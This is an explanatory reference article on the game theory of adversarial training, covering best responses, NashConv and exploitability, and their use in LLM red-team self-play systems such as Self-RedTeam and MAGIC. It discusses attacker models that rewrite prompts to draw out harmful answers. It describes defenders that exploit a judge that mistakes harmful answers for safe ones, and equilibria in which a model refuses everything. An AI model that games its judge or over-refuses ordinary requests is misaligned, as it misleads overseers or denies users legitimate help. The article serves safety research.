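# How closely adversarial training games approach exact best-response defence

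## What is an adversarial training game, and what is an exact best response?

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. An attacker searches for inputs on which the model, called the defender, fails. The defender then trains on those inputs, and the two steps repeat. Researchers developed much of the method on image classifiers, because a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. They now also use it on language models, where the attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers.

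An adversarial training game is a game in the mathematical sense, with two players, a set of options for each, and a payoff that depends on what both choose. Game theorists have proved strong results about such games, usually by assuming that the players respond to each other perfectly. Neural networks do not, because they have a fixed size, train for a limited time, and see only a sample of the possible inputs. How much of the theory applies to them depends on how far their responses fall short of perfect, which can be measured in several ways that are easy to confuse.

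### Players, payoffs and policies

The defender earns $u(d,a)$ when it plays policy $d$ against an attacker that plays policy $a$. A policy specifies what a player does in every situation. For example, an image classifier's policy gives a label to every possible image, and its attacker's policy makes a change to every image. In a zero-sum game the attacker earns $-u(d,a)$, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

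Each player also has a policy class, the set of policies it can express given its architecture, its trainable parameters and the constraints on its training. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022), the defender's class contains all networks of a given width and depth whose parameters stay within a size limit. The attacker's class contains all functions that shift an image by no more than a set distance.

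A toy game illustrates the definitions. A defender has two filters and can run only one at a time. Filter 1 stops attack 1 but misses attack 2, and filter 2 does the reverse. The defender scores 0 if it stops the attack and −1 if it misses.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Filter 2 | −1 | 0 |

### The game for images and for language models

For image classifiers the standard objective comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

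$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the defender's payoff is minus the loss. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$. This set often contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small limit. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 as a typical limit for the CIFAR collections of small photographs, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

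The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding, for each image, the allowed change that increases the loss most. The defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the average loss under these changes as low as possible. If that average is close to zero, the network is robust to every attack in $S$, but it may still fail on changes outside $S$, such as a larger alteration of the same pixels.

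Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write a similar objective for language models. The attacker's policy $\pi_A$ produces a prompt $y_A$, the defender's policy $\pi_D$ produces an answer $y_D$, and a judge, which is itself a trained model, gives the pair a score $r$ between −1 and 1:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

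Prompts have no natural equivalent of a pixel limit, so the attacker here isn't confined to small changes. In Self-RedTeam, the training system that Liu and colleagues built, the attacker rewrites a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless. The defender loses points for giving a harmful answer and also for refusing a harmless request, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything. A single model plays both roles under different instructions.

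The judge's scores determine the payoff in this game, so a best response is best by those scores, even when they are mistaken. The training rewards also include terms for correct formatting and for rewrites that keep the seed's intent. One player can gain on these terms without the other losing, so the game the model trains on is only approximately zero-sum.

### Best response, value and exploitability

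A best response to an attacker is the policy that scores highest against that attacker. It is exact if no other policy in the defender's class scores higher. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that fixing one player's policy turns the game into a single-player problem, with the opponent as part of the environment. The defender can then search for a best response using ordinary optimisation or reinforcement learning.

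The best-response gap is how much the defender could still gain against the present attacker:

$$\text{gap}(d,a)=\max_{d'}u(d',a)-u(d,a)$$

*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, calls the same quantity the "incentive to deviate". In the toy game, filter 1 earns 0 against attack 1 and no policy earns more, so its gap is 0. Against attack 2, filter 1 earns −1 and filter 2 would earn 0, so filter 1's gap is 1.

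A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other. The toy game has no such pair if both players stick to single options, because in every cell of the table the loser would do better by switching. This is one way training can cycle. The game does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Suppose the defender runs filter 1 with probability $p$. Attack 1 then gets through with probability $1-p$ and attack 2 with probability $p$. The attacker picks the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender's expected payoff is $-\max(p,\,1-p)$. The defender's best choice is $p=\tfrac12$, which guarantees an expected payoff of −0.5. The attacker can hold the defender to −0.5 by mixing its two attacks equally, so neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

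That payoff is the value of the game:

$$v=\max_{d}\min_{a}u(d,a)=\min_{a}\max_{d}u(d,a)$$

The two sides of the equation are equal in every finite zero-sum game with randomised policies. This is John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) start from it in their work on competing neural networks, *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*.

Exploitability compares the value with what a defender earns against the attacker that is worst for it:

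$$\text{exploitability}(d)=v-\min_{a}u(d,a)$$

This formula does not include the attacker that the defender currently faces. Filter 1's worst payoff is −1, against attack 2, so its exploitability is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5.

NashConv describes the pair of players together. It adds up what each could gain by switching, alone, to a best response:

$$\text{NashConv}(d,a)=\big[\max_{d'}u(d',a)-u(d,a)\big]+\big[u(d,a)-\min_{a'}u(d,a')\big]$$

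When filter 1 faces attack 1, the defender cannot gain by switching, but the attacker gains 1 by switching to attack 2, so NashConv is 1. NashConv is zero exactly when the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that if NashConv is at most $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching alone. The two $u(d,a)$ terms in the formula cancel, leaving the defender's exploitability plus the attacker's. Filter 1 and attack 1 each contribute 0.5 to this sum.

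Published exploitability figures may not be comparable, because authors define the term differently. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use it to mean NashConv itself in two-player games, while Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players. Exact figures are also scarce outside small games. *NashDreamer* (2026) still computes NashConv by working through the entire tree of possible play, which is infeasible for a game the size of Go.

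### A perfect answer to the present attacker

The toy game gives these results for five pairings, where "even mix" means choosing each option half the time.

| Defender | Attacker | Payoff | Best-response gap | Exploitability of defender | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | Attack 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Filter 1 | Attack 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Filter 1 | Even mix | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
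| Even mix | Attack 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Even mix | Even mix | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the defender wins every time, so its best-response gap is zero, but it will lose every time once the attacker switches to attack 2. The gap doesn't measure this weakness, even when the defender plays against the equilibrium attacker. Both filters earn −0.5 against an even mix of attacks, so filter 1 is an exact best response there, while its exploitability stays at 0.5.

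The two measures can move in opposite directions. A defender that runs filters 1 and 2 equally often has a gap of 0.5 against attack 1, because it wastes half its effort on filter 2. If it trains against that attacker until it always runs filter 1, the gap falls to 0, but its exploitability rises from 0 to 0.5 because it now does worse against its worst-case opponent.

Trained agents show the same pattern. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in separate runs with different random starting points, then matched agents from different runs. On one small map, the agents scored 34.2% less on average with an unfamiliar opponent than with their training partner, and on another map they scored 71.7% less. In a game of gathering apples, where the players hardly need to react to each other, the drop was 0.3%. Laser tag is not zero-sum, and the unfamiliar agents had not trained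 to exploit anyone, so these percentages measure overfitting to a training partner rather than exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a simplified six-card version of the game. The agent lost 0.72 per game against a strong, near-equilibrium opponent. Its exact NashConv was 4.78, which means a best-responding opponent would win about 2.4 per game, averaged over the two seats. An agent that played at random had a NashConv of 4.74. The trained agent was therefore no better than random play in the worst case, and the match against a single strong opponent did not reveal most of this weakness.

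### Who moves first

The defender's payoff also depends on who commits to a policy first. In the toy game, the defender earns −1 if it has to pick one filter and the attacker sees which. It earns 0 if the attacker has to commit to one attack and the defender sees it. If both choose at the same time and randomise, the defender earns −0.5 on average.

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits and the other replies. Gao and colleagues model adversarial training this way, with the classifier as leader and the attacker as follower. They chose a Stackelberg game because the simultaneous game may have no Nash equilibrium when the network's structure is fixed. Their game has the same solution as the objective of Mądry and colleagues. For one loss function, they prove that the resulting network has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with the same structure. Pinot and colleagues prove that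 their own classification game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises and the attacker is penalised even slightly for its changes.

Randomising removes the advantage of moving second. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* with an example similar to the two filters. Points of one class sit at 0 on a line, points of the other class sit at −1 and 1, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. If the attacker knows which of two simple classifiers is in use, it can make that classifier get every point wrong. A defender that flips a coin between them gets three quarters of the points wrong, because the attacker has to push each point at 0 either left or right, and each push fools only one classifier. If the attacker always pushes right, the defender can choose the classifier that isn't fooled and reduce the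 error to one half. If the attacker also flips a coin, the error returns to three quarters, and neither side can improve by changing strategy.

Meunier and colleagues prove that when both sides may randomise, the value of the general game does not depend on which side commits first. The attacker may know the defender's probabilities, but not which filter was drawn. If it can see which filter is running, it again gets a payoff of 1 every time.

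With language models, the order of moves within a round is separate from the order of commitment. Within a round, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender reads it before answering, but the defender answers with its existing weights and cannot retrain first. Read literally, the objective of Liu and colleagues has the attacker commit and the defender adapt, the reverse of the image objective. This fairly describes the defender's half of training. After release the order is reversed, because the developer has committed to a set of weights and attackers can study the model's behaviour for as long as they like. The best-response gap is therefore a natural measure of progress within a round of training, while exploitability is closer to what matters after release.

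### Why trained networks respond only approximately

An exact best response is easy to write down in a few cases. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial training as alternating best responses, in which the attacker responds to the latest model and then the defender responds to the latest attack. For a linear classifier, the attacker's exact response is a one-line formula that moves every feature by the full permitted amount in the direction that counts against the correct label. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers approximate the attacker's response with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that raise the loss and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the allowed set. They approximate the defender's response with stochastic gradient descent on the weights.

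These searches can stop short of the best answer because neither player's problem has the smooth, single-peaked shape that would guarantee finding it. Mądry and colleagues tested the attacker's side by restarting their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that gradient methods would not find much stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues accept, however, that isolated and much more damaging changes to an image could exist.

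Oliehoek and colleagues define a resource-bounded best response as the best policy among those a player can actually compute. The term covers searches that get stuck at a local optimum as well as those that run out of time. Two players may each fail to find an improvement and still be far from a Nash equilibrium. They argue that more computing power alone may not help when gradient training can only take small steps. But if each player's search always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best response, any pair of policies that neither search can improve is also within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium. A halt in improvement during training is therefore evidence of equilibrium only to the extent that the searches were strong.

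Capacity is a different limit, because a best response is exact only relative to a class of networks. Gao and colleagues note that a wider and deeper class can never have a worse optimum under attack than a smaller class it contains. A small network may therefore be the exact best response in its own class but a poor one in a larger class. If the toy defender gains a third filter that stops both attacks, the value of the game rises from −0.5 to 0. Filter 1 behaves as before, and its gap against attack 1 is still 0, but its exploitability doubles from 0.5 to 1.

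Both objectives average over all possible images, or all prompts the attacker might write, but training uses a finite sample. For language models, the sample is also biased because the attacker generates it. A prompt that the current attacker almost never writes has almost no effect on the defender's average payoff, so the defender can answer it badly and still be very close to an exact best response. Theorems that guarantee safe answers at equilibrium rule this out by assuming that the attacker would switch to the neglected prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is "challenging in practice".

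## What does theory promise if both players play exactly?

At an exact Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt the attacker could send, including prompts it never sends. Liu and colleagues prove this in Theorem 1 of their work on Self-RedTeam, under assumptions about how the judge scores answers. Half of the proof requires the defender to play optimally and the other half requires the attacker to, so the proof also shows what goes wrong when either player plays suboptimally.

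### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to a purely zero-sum version of the game, in which the judge's score is the whole payoff. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe answer scores 0 or more. A refusal scores exactly 0 whatever the prompt, because it is safe but not useful. Liu and colleagues consider this scoring realistic because most reward models in safety training rate both harmfulness and helpfulness.

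Let $R_d(q)$ be the average score of defender $d$ on prompt $q$. The claim is that if $(d^*,a^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then $R_{d^*}(q)\ge 0$ for every prompt $q$.

Start with the defender. If it switched to refusing everything, it would earn 0 against any attacker. A defender at equilibrium cannot gain by switching, so it must already earn at least that much:

$$u(d^*,a^*)\ge 0$$

This inequality depends on the defender being optimal. Now suppose the attacker switched to sending the single prompt $q$ every time. The defender would then earn $R_{d^*}(q)$. An attacker at equilibrium cannot lower the defender's payoff by switching, so

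$$R_{d^*}(q)\ge u(d^*,a^*)\ge 0$$

The new inequality depends on the attacker being optimal. Liu and colleagues make the same argument by contradiction. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, an optimal attacker would send only that prompt and keep the defender's payoff at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so it was not playing optimally.

If only the attacker is optimal, the defender can be unsafe on every prompt. A defender that complies with every harmful request gets a payoff of −1, and the attacker cannot do better by changing its strategy. If only the defender is optimal, it can still be unsafe on any prompt the attacker never sends, because those prompts do not affect its payoff.

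The proof also assumes that each player could switch to the alternative policy. A language model can easily refuse everything, but an attacker that only rewrites seed requests in a certain style may be unable to write some prompts, and the theorem does not cover those prompts. In Self-RedTeam, one network plays both roles, so neither player can really switch alone. Liu and colleagues also note that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one.

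### How the guarantee weakens near an equilibrium

Theorem 1 does not cover approximate equilibria. The following bound is this reference's own calculation, using the same two alternative policies. NashConv, the total that both players could gain by switching alone, simplifies to

$$\text{NashConv}(d,a)=\max_{d'}u(d',a)-\min_{a'}u(d,a')$$

The first term is at least 0, because the defender could refuse everything. The second term is at most $R_d(q)$ for any prompt $q$, because the attacker could send only $q$. Therefore, for every prompt,

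$$R_d(q)\ge-\text{NashConv}(d,a)$$

To turn this into a probability, suppose the defender answers $q$ unsafely with probability $p$, and the best safe answer to $q$ scores $s$. Its average score is then at most $-p+s(1-p)$, which gives

$$p\le\frac{s+\text{NashConv}(d,a)}{1+s}$$

For a harmful request, the best safe answer may be a refusal, so $s=0$ and the unsafe probability is at most NashConv. If NashConv is 0.05, the chance of an unsafe answer to any one request is at most 5%. This bound gives less protection when attackers can try repeatedly. At 5% per independent attempt, someone who sends the same request 14 times is more likely than not to get at least one unsafe answer.

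If a safe answer can score 1, the same NashConv allows 52.5% unsafe answers, because good answers can offset harmful ones in the average. Even a NashConv of zero allows 50%. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful requests and the defender refuses them, so the payoff is 0. Another question has both an excellent safe answer and a harmful one, and the defender would give each half the time. The average score on that question is also 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it. These two strategies form an exact Nash equilibrium, yet half the answers to that question would be harmful. Theorem 1 excludes this case only because Liu and colleagues write the defender's reply to each prompt as a single fixed answer.

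The bound uses NashConv because a defender with a small best-response gap can still be exploited. Suppose the defender always complies with one harmful request, which makes up one in a thousand of the attacker's prompts, and refuses the rest. Its payoff is −0.001 and its best-response gap is 0.001. But the attacker could gain 0.999 by sending that request every time, so NashConv is 1 and the bound gives no protection.

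### What reward shaping does to the guarantee

Self-RedTeam's training reward includes extra terms for format and for keeping the seed's intent, and these can invalidate the attacker's half of the proof. An attacker might not send a prompt that would elicit a harmful answer because it would lose more reward on these terms than it would gain from the answer.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues respond by treating the extra terms as limits on the policy classes. Both players must follow the format, the attacker must remain able to write benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse benign requests. Within these classes, the payoff consists only of the scores for harm and refusal, so the game is zero-sum again. They conclude that the guarantee "applies verbatim" against every attacker in the permitted class.

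The proof of that conclusion must change under the new limits. It relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the limits exclude because it refuses benign requests. It also relies on an attacker that always sends the same prompt, so if that prompt is harmful, the attacker no longer writes benign ones. The argument still works if each player changes only how it handles harmful requests. The attacker sends its most damaging prompt whenever its seed is harmful, and the defender refuses harmful requests while treating benign ones as before. However, the defender must now be able to tell harmful requests from benign ones, which refusing everything did not require.

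Because training cannot enforce such limits exactly, Self-RedTeam replaces them with penalties of weight $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the penalised game becomes the constrained one. For a large but finite $\lambda$, Liu and colleagues cite standard results showing that the solution stays within a bounded distance of the constrained equilibrium, but they do not quantify that distance. As evidence that the penalties are strong enough, they note that nearly all the defender's answers in training were harmless. This supports the claim that the defender is close to optimal, but because the prompts all came from the training attacker, it is little evidence of whether a better attacker could do more damage.

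### Requiring a best response to every prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter kind of equilibrium. MAGIC is a training system similar to Self-RedTeam, but with separate networks for the attacker and the defender. Its game is sequential because the defender reads the prompt before answering, so each prompt opens a subgame, a smaller game in which only the defender has a move left.

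In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender plays a best response in every subgame, including those that the attacker never opens. Writing $r_D(q,y)$ for the defender's reward when it gives answer $y$ to prompt $q$, the condition is

$$d^*(\cdot\mid q)\in\arg\max_{d(\cdot\mid q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim d(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r_D(q,y)\big]\quad\text{for every prompt }q$$

The attacker chooses the prompts that maximise its own reward against this defender. A Nash equilibrium requires less of the defender, which only has to maximise its average reward over the prompts the attacker actually sends.

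Wen and colleagues assume that every prompt has at least one safe fallback, such as a refusal, with a reward of 0 or more. They then prove that every answer a best-responding defender might give earns at least 0. For any prompt, a best response gives only answers with the highest available reward, since moving probability from a worse answer to one of these would raise the average. Because the fallback is always available, that highest reward is at least 0.

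This rules out a defender that gives an excellent answer half the time and a harmful one the other half. Wen and colleagues present it as their main advantage over Theorem 1, which they read as guaranteeing safety only on average. The improvement applies to prompts the attacker does not send, because a defender at an exact Nash equilibrium must already give only top-scoring answers to the prompts it does send. Any other answer would lower the defender's payoff.

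The proof holds for any attacker, optimal or not, as long as the defender responds optimally to every possible prompt. It also does not require the game to be zero-sum, because the guarantee involves only the defender's reward.

Being close to this equilibrium also gives better protection than being close to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the defender's average score on every prompt is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score for that prompt. If unsafe answers score −1 and the best safe answer scores $s$, the unsafe probability is at most $\varepsilon/(1+s)$. This is again a calculation made for this reference. With a tolerance of 0.05, the two conditions give these limits on unsafe answers to any one prompt:

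| Condition | Best safe answer scores 0 | Best safe answer scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| NashConv is at most 0.05 | 5% | 52.5% |
| Within 0.05 of a best response on every prompt | 5% | 2.5% |

Subgame perfect equilibrium, the stricter condition, is harder to reach and to check. Wen and colleagues accept that computing one exactly is generally intractable for large language models, so they approximate it by freezing each player in turn while the other trains. When the defender trains, it samples four answers to each attack and shifts towards those that score above the average of the four. The attacks all come from the current attacker, so the defender is not trained directly on the prompts that distinguish this equilibrium from an ordinary Nash equilibrium. *DACE* (2026) adopts the same equilibrium and guarantee, but describes training as drifting away from the equilibrium into local optima.

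### Refusing everything can also be an equilibrium

A defender can be safe without being useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assumptions of Theorem 1 allow two very different equilibria. In one, the defender refuses every prompt. In the other, it behaves like an oracle, refusing or safely handling malicious prompts and giving the most helpful safe answer to all others.

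The construction divides prompts into two groups. For a malicious prompt, no safe answer scores more than 0, so a refusal is as good as any other answer. For any other prompt, some helpful answer scores above 0. An attacker facing the oracle would only lose by sending a prompt from the second group, so at equilibrium it sends only malicious ones. Against that attacker, the oracle and the defender that refuses everything both earn 0, and neither can do better. The attacker cannot push either below 0.

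La Malfa and colleagues establish the refusing equilibrium by considering attackers close to a reference policy that concentrates on prompts where only refusal is worthwhile. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one policy into the other. They prove that moving a share $\delta$ of the attacker's probability changes any fixed defender's payoff by at most $2\delta$. A 1% shift could therefore give the defender up to 0.02 more for answering instead of refusing. Even a small gain would break the equilibrium, so they also require that no defender can earn more than 0 against the attacker.

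This equilibrium exists with or without a neighbourhood of similar attackers. A defender that refuses everything earns 0 against every attacker, so it forms an equilibrium with any attacker that sends only malicious prompts. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) contains a similar result for a game in which the attacker always has malicious intent. The defender earns −1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, so refusing at every point guarantees the highest available payoff, 0, and forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker.

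The objection is therefore correct for the game in Theorem 1, where a proof of safety at equilibrium does not show that the model is useful. Subgame perfection removes part of the problem because it requires a best response even to questions the attacker never asks. If a benign question has a helpful answer that scores above 0, refusing it is not a best response, so refusing everything is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame perfect one. This only works if the reward favours helpful answers. In the game of *Reflections and Fragments*, no answer scores above 0, so refusing everything is a best response at every point.

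### Whether rewards for helpful answers solve the problem

The systems that researchers train do reward helpfulness. In both Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, half of the seed requests are benign, and each answer gets one score for harm and a second for whether the defender was right to refuse or to answer. In MAGIC, the harm score is plus or minus 1 and the refusal score is plus or minus 0.5. Adding the two gives the defender's reward in each case:

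| Seed request | Defender's answer | Harm score | Refusal score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Unsafe answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benign | Safe answer | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benign | Unsafe answer | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Refusing a benign request still earns the defender 0.5, because the refusal is harmless, but answering it safely earns 1.5. If the attacker can choose any prompt, refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium. The attacker would send only benign requests to limit the defender to 0.5, and the defender would then earn more by answering them.

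With these scores, the best answer earns 1.5 whether the request is harmful or benign, so the attacker no longer has a reason to avoid benign requests. If the defender's class contains a policy that always gives the best answer, the value of the game is 1.5. A defender at equilibrium must guarantee that value on every prompt, which it can do only by behaving as the oracle does, refusing all harmful requests and answering all benign ones safely.

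Equalising the best scores also improves the approximate guarantee. If NashConv is at most 0.05, the defender's average on every prompt is at least 1.45. An unsafe answer to a harmful request loses 3 points compared with a refusal, so the defender can give one at most 1.7% of the time. Refusing a benign request loses 1 point, so it can do that at most 5% of the time. The earlier figure of 52.5% came from a game in which the defender's best score was much higher on some prompts than on others.

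This result assumes that the defender can tell which requests are harmful. In MAGIC, the refusal score depends on whether the original seed was harmful, but the defender sees only the attacker's rewrite. Suppose the attacker ignores its seeds and writes the same mixture of prompts for harmful and benign ones. Half of the prompts come from each kind of seed, so refusing and answering safely both earn 1 on average, and refusing everything is again a best response. The attacker cannot reduce that average by rewriting differently, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

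Self-RedTeam largely avoids this problem because the judge labels the rewritten prompt directly, and the attacker earns extra reward if that label matches the seed's. But the defender must still separate harmful prompts from benign ones as the judge does. If no policy in its class can do this, the best available policy may be one that refuses too much.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) treats usefulness differently. The defender should respond to a harmful request with safe information on a related subject instead of a bare refusal, and still answer benign requests directly. The attacker and defender can have separate reward functions that do not sum to zero. The proof of Theorem 1 no longer works in such a game, because the prompt that gives the attacker the highest reward may not be the one that gives the defender the lowest. The argument of Wen and colleagues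 would still apply if every prompt had a safe fallback with a reward of at least 0.

### The guarantee concerns the judge's verdict

In all of these theorems, "safe" means that the judge scores the answer at least 0. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the defender's responses as safe "as judged by a reward model". They also report that their safety gains held up under judges not used in training, which suggests that the defender did not merely learn one judge's mistakes. Still, the theorem covers every possible prompt, so it guarantees real safety only if the judge scores every harmful answer the defender might give below 0.

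Agreement between judges' averages is much weaker evidence. Wen and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard, score one language model's answers to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. GPT-4o counted 25.6% of the attacks as successful (82) and Qwen3Guard 24.1% (77). With those totals, the judges could have disagreed on as few as 5 answers or as many as 159. GPT-4o also rated the answers as more harmful, with an average score of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for Qwen3Guard.

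More exact play can make a judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a safe and helpful one and scores it 0.8. In the game of Theorem 1, a refusal scores 0, so a defender playing an exact best response would prefer the harmful answer to refusing. A separate reward for correct refusals gives some protection. In Self-RedTeam, refusing still earns more than the harmful answer, unless the judge also mistakes the request for a benign one.

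The attacker has no incentive to expose harmful answers that the judge wrongly scores as safe. It earns its reward when the judge scores an answer as unsafe, so these answers count as losses. An attacker playing optimally would move on to other prompts, and the defender would have no reason to change its answers.

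## How is the distance from exact play measured?

Exact measurement works only in small games. For Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues computed a best response in 30 millionths of a second. The same calculation is barely manageable for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. The version without betting limits has about $10^{160}$, and Go has about $10^{170}$. In games of that size, researchers train a new player against the one being tested and measure how much it gains, so the estimate depends on how well the new player learns.

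### Games with a computable optimum

Some large classification games have an optimum that a computer can find. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) studies games in which a defender classifies incoming items, such as card payments, as attacks or legitimate traffic. Attackers choose which items to send, while legitimate users follow a fixed pattern. The defender may use any classifier, including a randomised one, so only its probability of flagging each possible item matters. It loses money when it misses an attack or flags a legitimate item.

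Suppose a fraudster gains the amount $A$ of a payment that goes through and nothing from one that the bank flags. If the bank wants to hold the fraudster's average gain to $G$, it must flag a payment of size $A$ with probability

$$\pi(A)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{G}{A}\right)$$

Flagging more often would only add false alarms. The whole policy therefore depends on one number, and the bank's loss is

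$$L(G)=p\,G+(1-p)\sum_A C(A)\,P_0(A)\,\pi(A)$$

where $p$ is the share of payments that are attacks, $C(A)$ is the cost of a false alarm and $P_0(A)$ is the share of legitimate payments that have size $A$. A lower $G$ means less fraud but more false alarms. With several types of attacker there is one such number for each, and a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve exactly, finds the best values.

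Roussillon and Loiseau also trained defenders on random samples, without information about how common attacks were or how legitimate users behaved. They divided the optimal loss by the trained defender's loss, so 100% means perfect training. A ratio of 95% means no attacker can push the defender's loss more than about 5.3% above the optimum, because 1/0.95 is about 1.053.

In a simulated bank with 25,692 possible payment sizes, the average ratio was close to 100% with 5,000 training examples, even though in most settings only about one run in five found the exact optimum. In a game with random payoffs, four types of attacker and 524,288 possible items, training never found the exact optimum, but 100 examples were enough for a nearly perfect ratio. A defender can thus miss the exact optimum and still be very hard to exploit. But these defenders had a large advantage because they knew the attackers'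 payoffs and had at most four numbers to learn. The form of the best policy was already known from theory, which left only those numbers to find, and nobody has a comparable formula for a language model.

### Training an exploiter

Approximate exploitability replaces the exact best response with a learned one. The evaluator freezes a policy, trains a new agent (the exploiter) solely to beat it, and reports how much the exploiter wins. Timbers and colleagues based their exploiter on AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing itself. Before each move, the exploiter simulates many possible continuations. A neural network suggests which ones to explore and estimates who is winning, and the network is then trained on the results. In card games, the exploiter does not see the frozen policy's cards, but it uses that policy's probabilities to infer which cards are likely.

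Adding the exploiter's winnings in both seats gives an estimate of NashConv without needing the value of the game. In small games, and against very simple players in a larger one, the exact figure is available for comparison:

| Game | Frozen policy | Exploiter's winnings | Exact NashConv | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Plays at random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained agent | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |
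| Liar's Dice | Trained agent | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Texas hold'em, restricted bets | Plays at random | 8.71 | 8.80 | 99% |
| Texas hold'em, restricted bets | Always calls | 1.61 | 2.33 | 69% |

When the exploiter stored a separate value for each situation in Leduc poker instead of using a neural network, it found 99.6% of the available winnings against the random player. The 14% shortfall in the first row therefore comes largely from the network's approximation.

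An older poker method called local best response did much better against the player that always calls, finding 99% of the available winnings. It looks only a short way ahead and assumes that the opponent will call, as this player always does. Against the random player, it found only 65%. Neither exploiter was better against both players, so someone who ran only one would have badly underestimated how exploitable one of the players was.

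The learned exploiter also needs a lot of computation. It took 150 seconds in Leduc poker, five million times as long as the exact calculation. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised processors for a day, but those games have no exact calculation to use instead.

### A failed attack may mean a weak attacker

Whatever exploiter $a'$ the evaluator trains, the worst possible attacker does at least as much damage. It follows that

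$$\text{exploitability}(d)\;\ge\;v-u(d,a')$$

An exploiter therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. A win shows a real weakness, apart from sampling error in the score, but a loss could mean either that the defender is strong or that the exploiter is weak. The formula also requires the game value $v$, which nobody knows for a large language game, but a lower limit on $v$ is enough. Where a defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, as in the safety theorem of Liu and colleagues, $v$ is at least 0. An exploiter that holds the defender to an average of −0.3 then shows that exploitability is at least 0.3.

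Timbers and colleagues got opposite results in chess and Go. In chess, they trained their own AlphaZero agent for 400,000 steps and attacked saved versions of it with an exploiter. The exploiter beat the version from step 50,000 but none from step 100,000 onwards. They suspect the exploiter never found a first win, so had nothing to learn from. The agent was still far from perfect, since it could not beat the standard chess program Stockfish above level 5. The failed attacks are therefore poor evidence that the later versions had no serious weaknesses.

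The exploiter also learned to beat their Go agent reliably, although that agent looked stronger. Its network won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go, without searching ahead. Giving the agent more search made the exploit take longer to find but didn't prevent it. The exploiter steered games towards nearly full boards that the agent misjudged. The agent then passed, predicting a win, and lost under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win, so the exploit partly reflects how the programmers defined the payoff. Other researchers later trained exploiters against much stronger Go programs.

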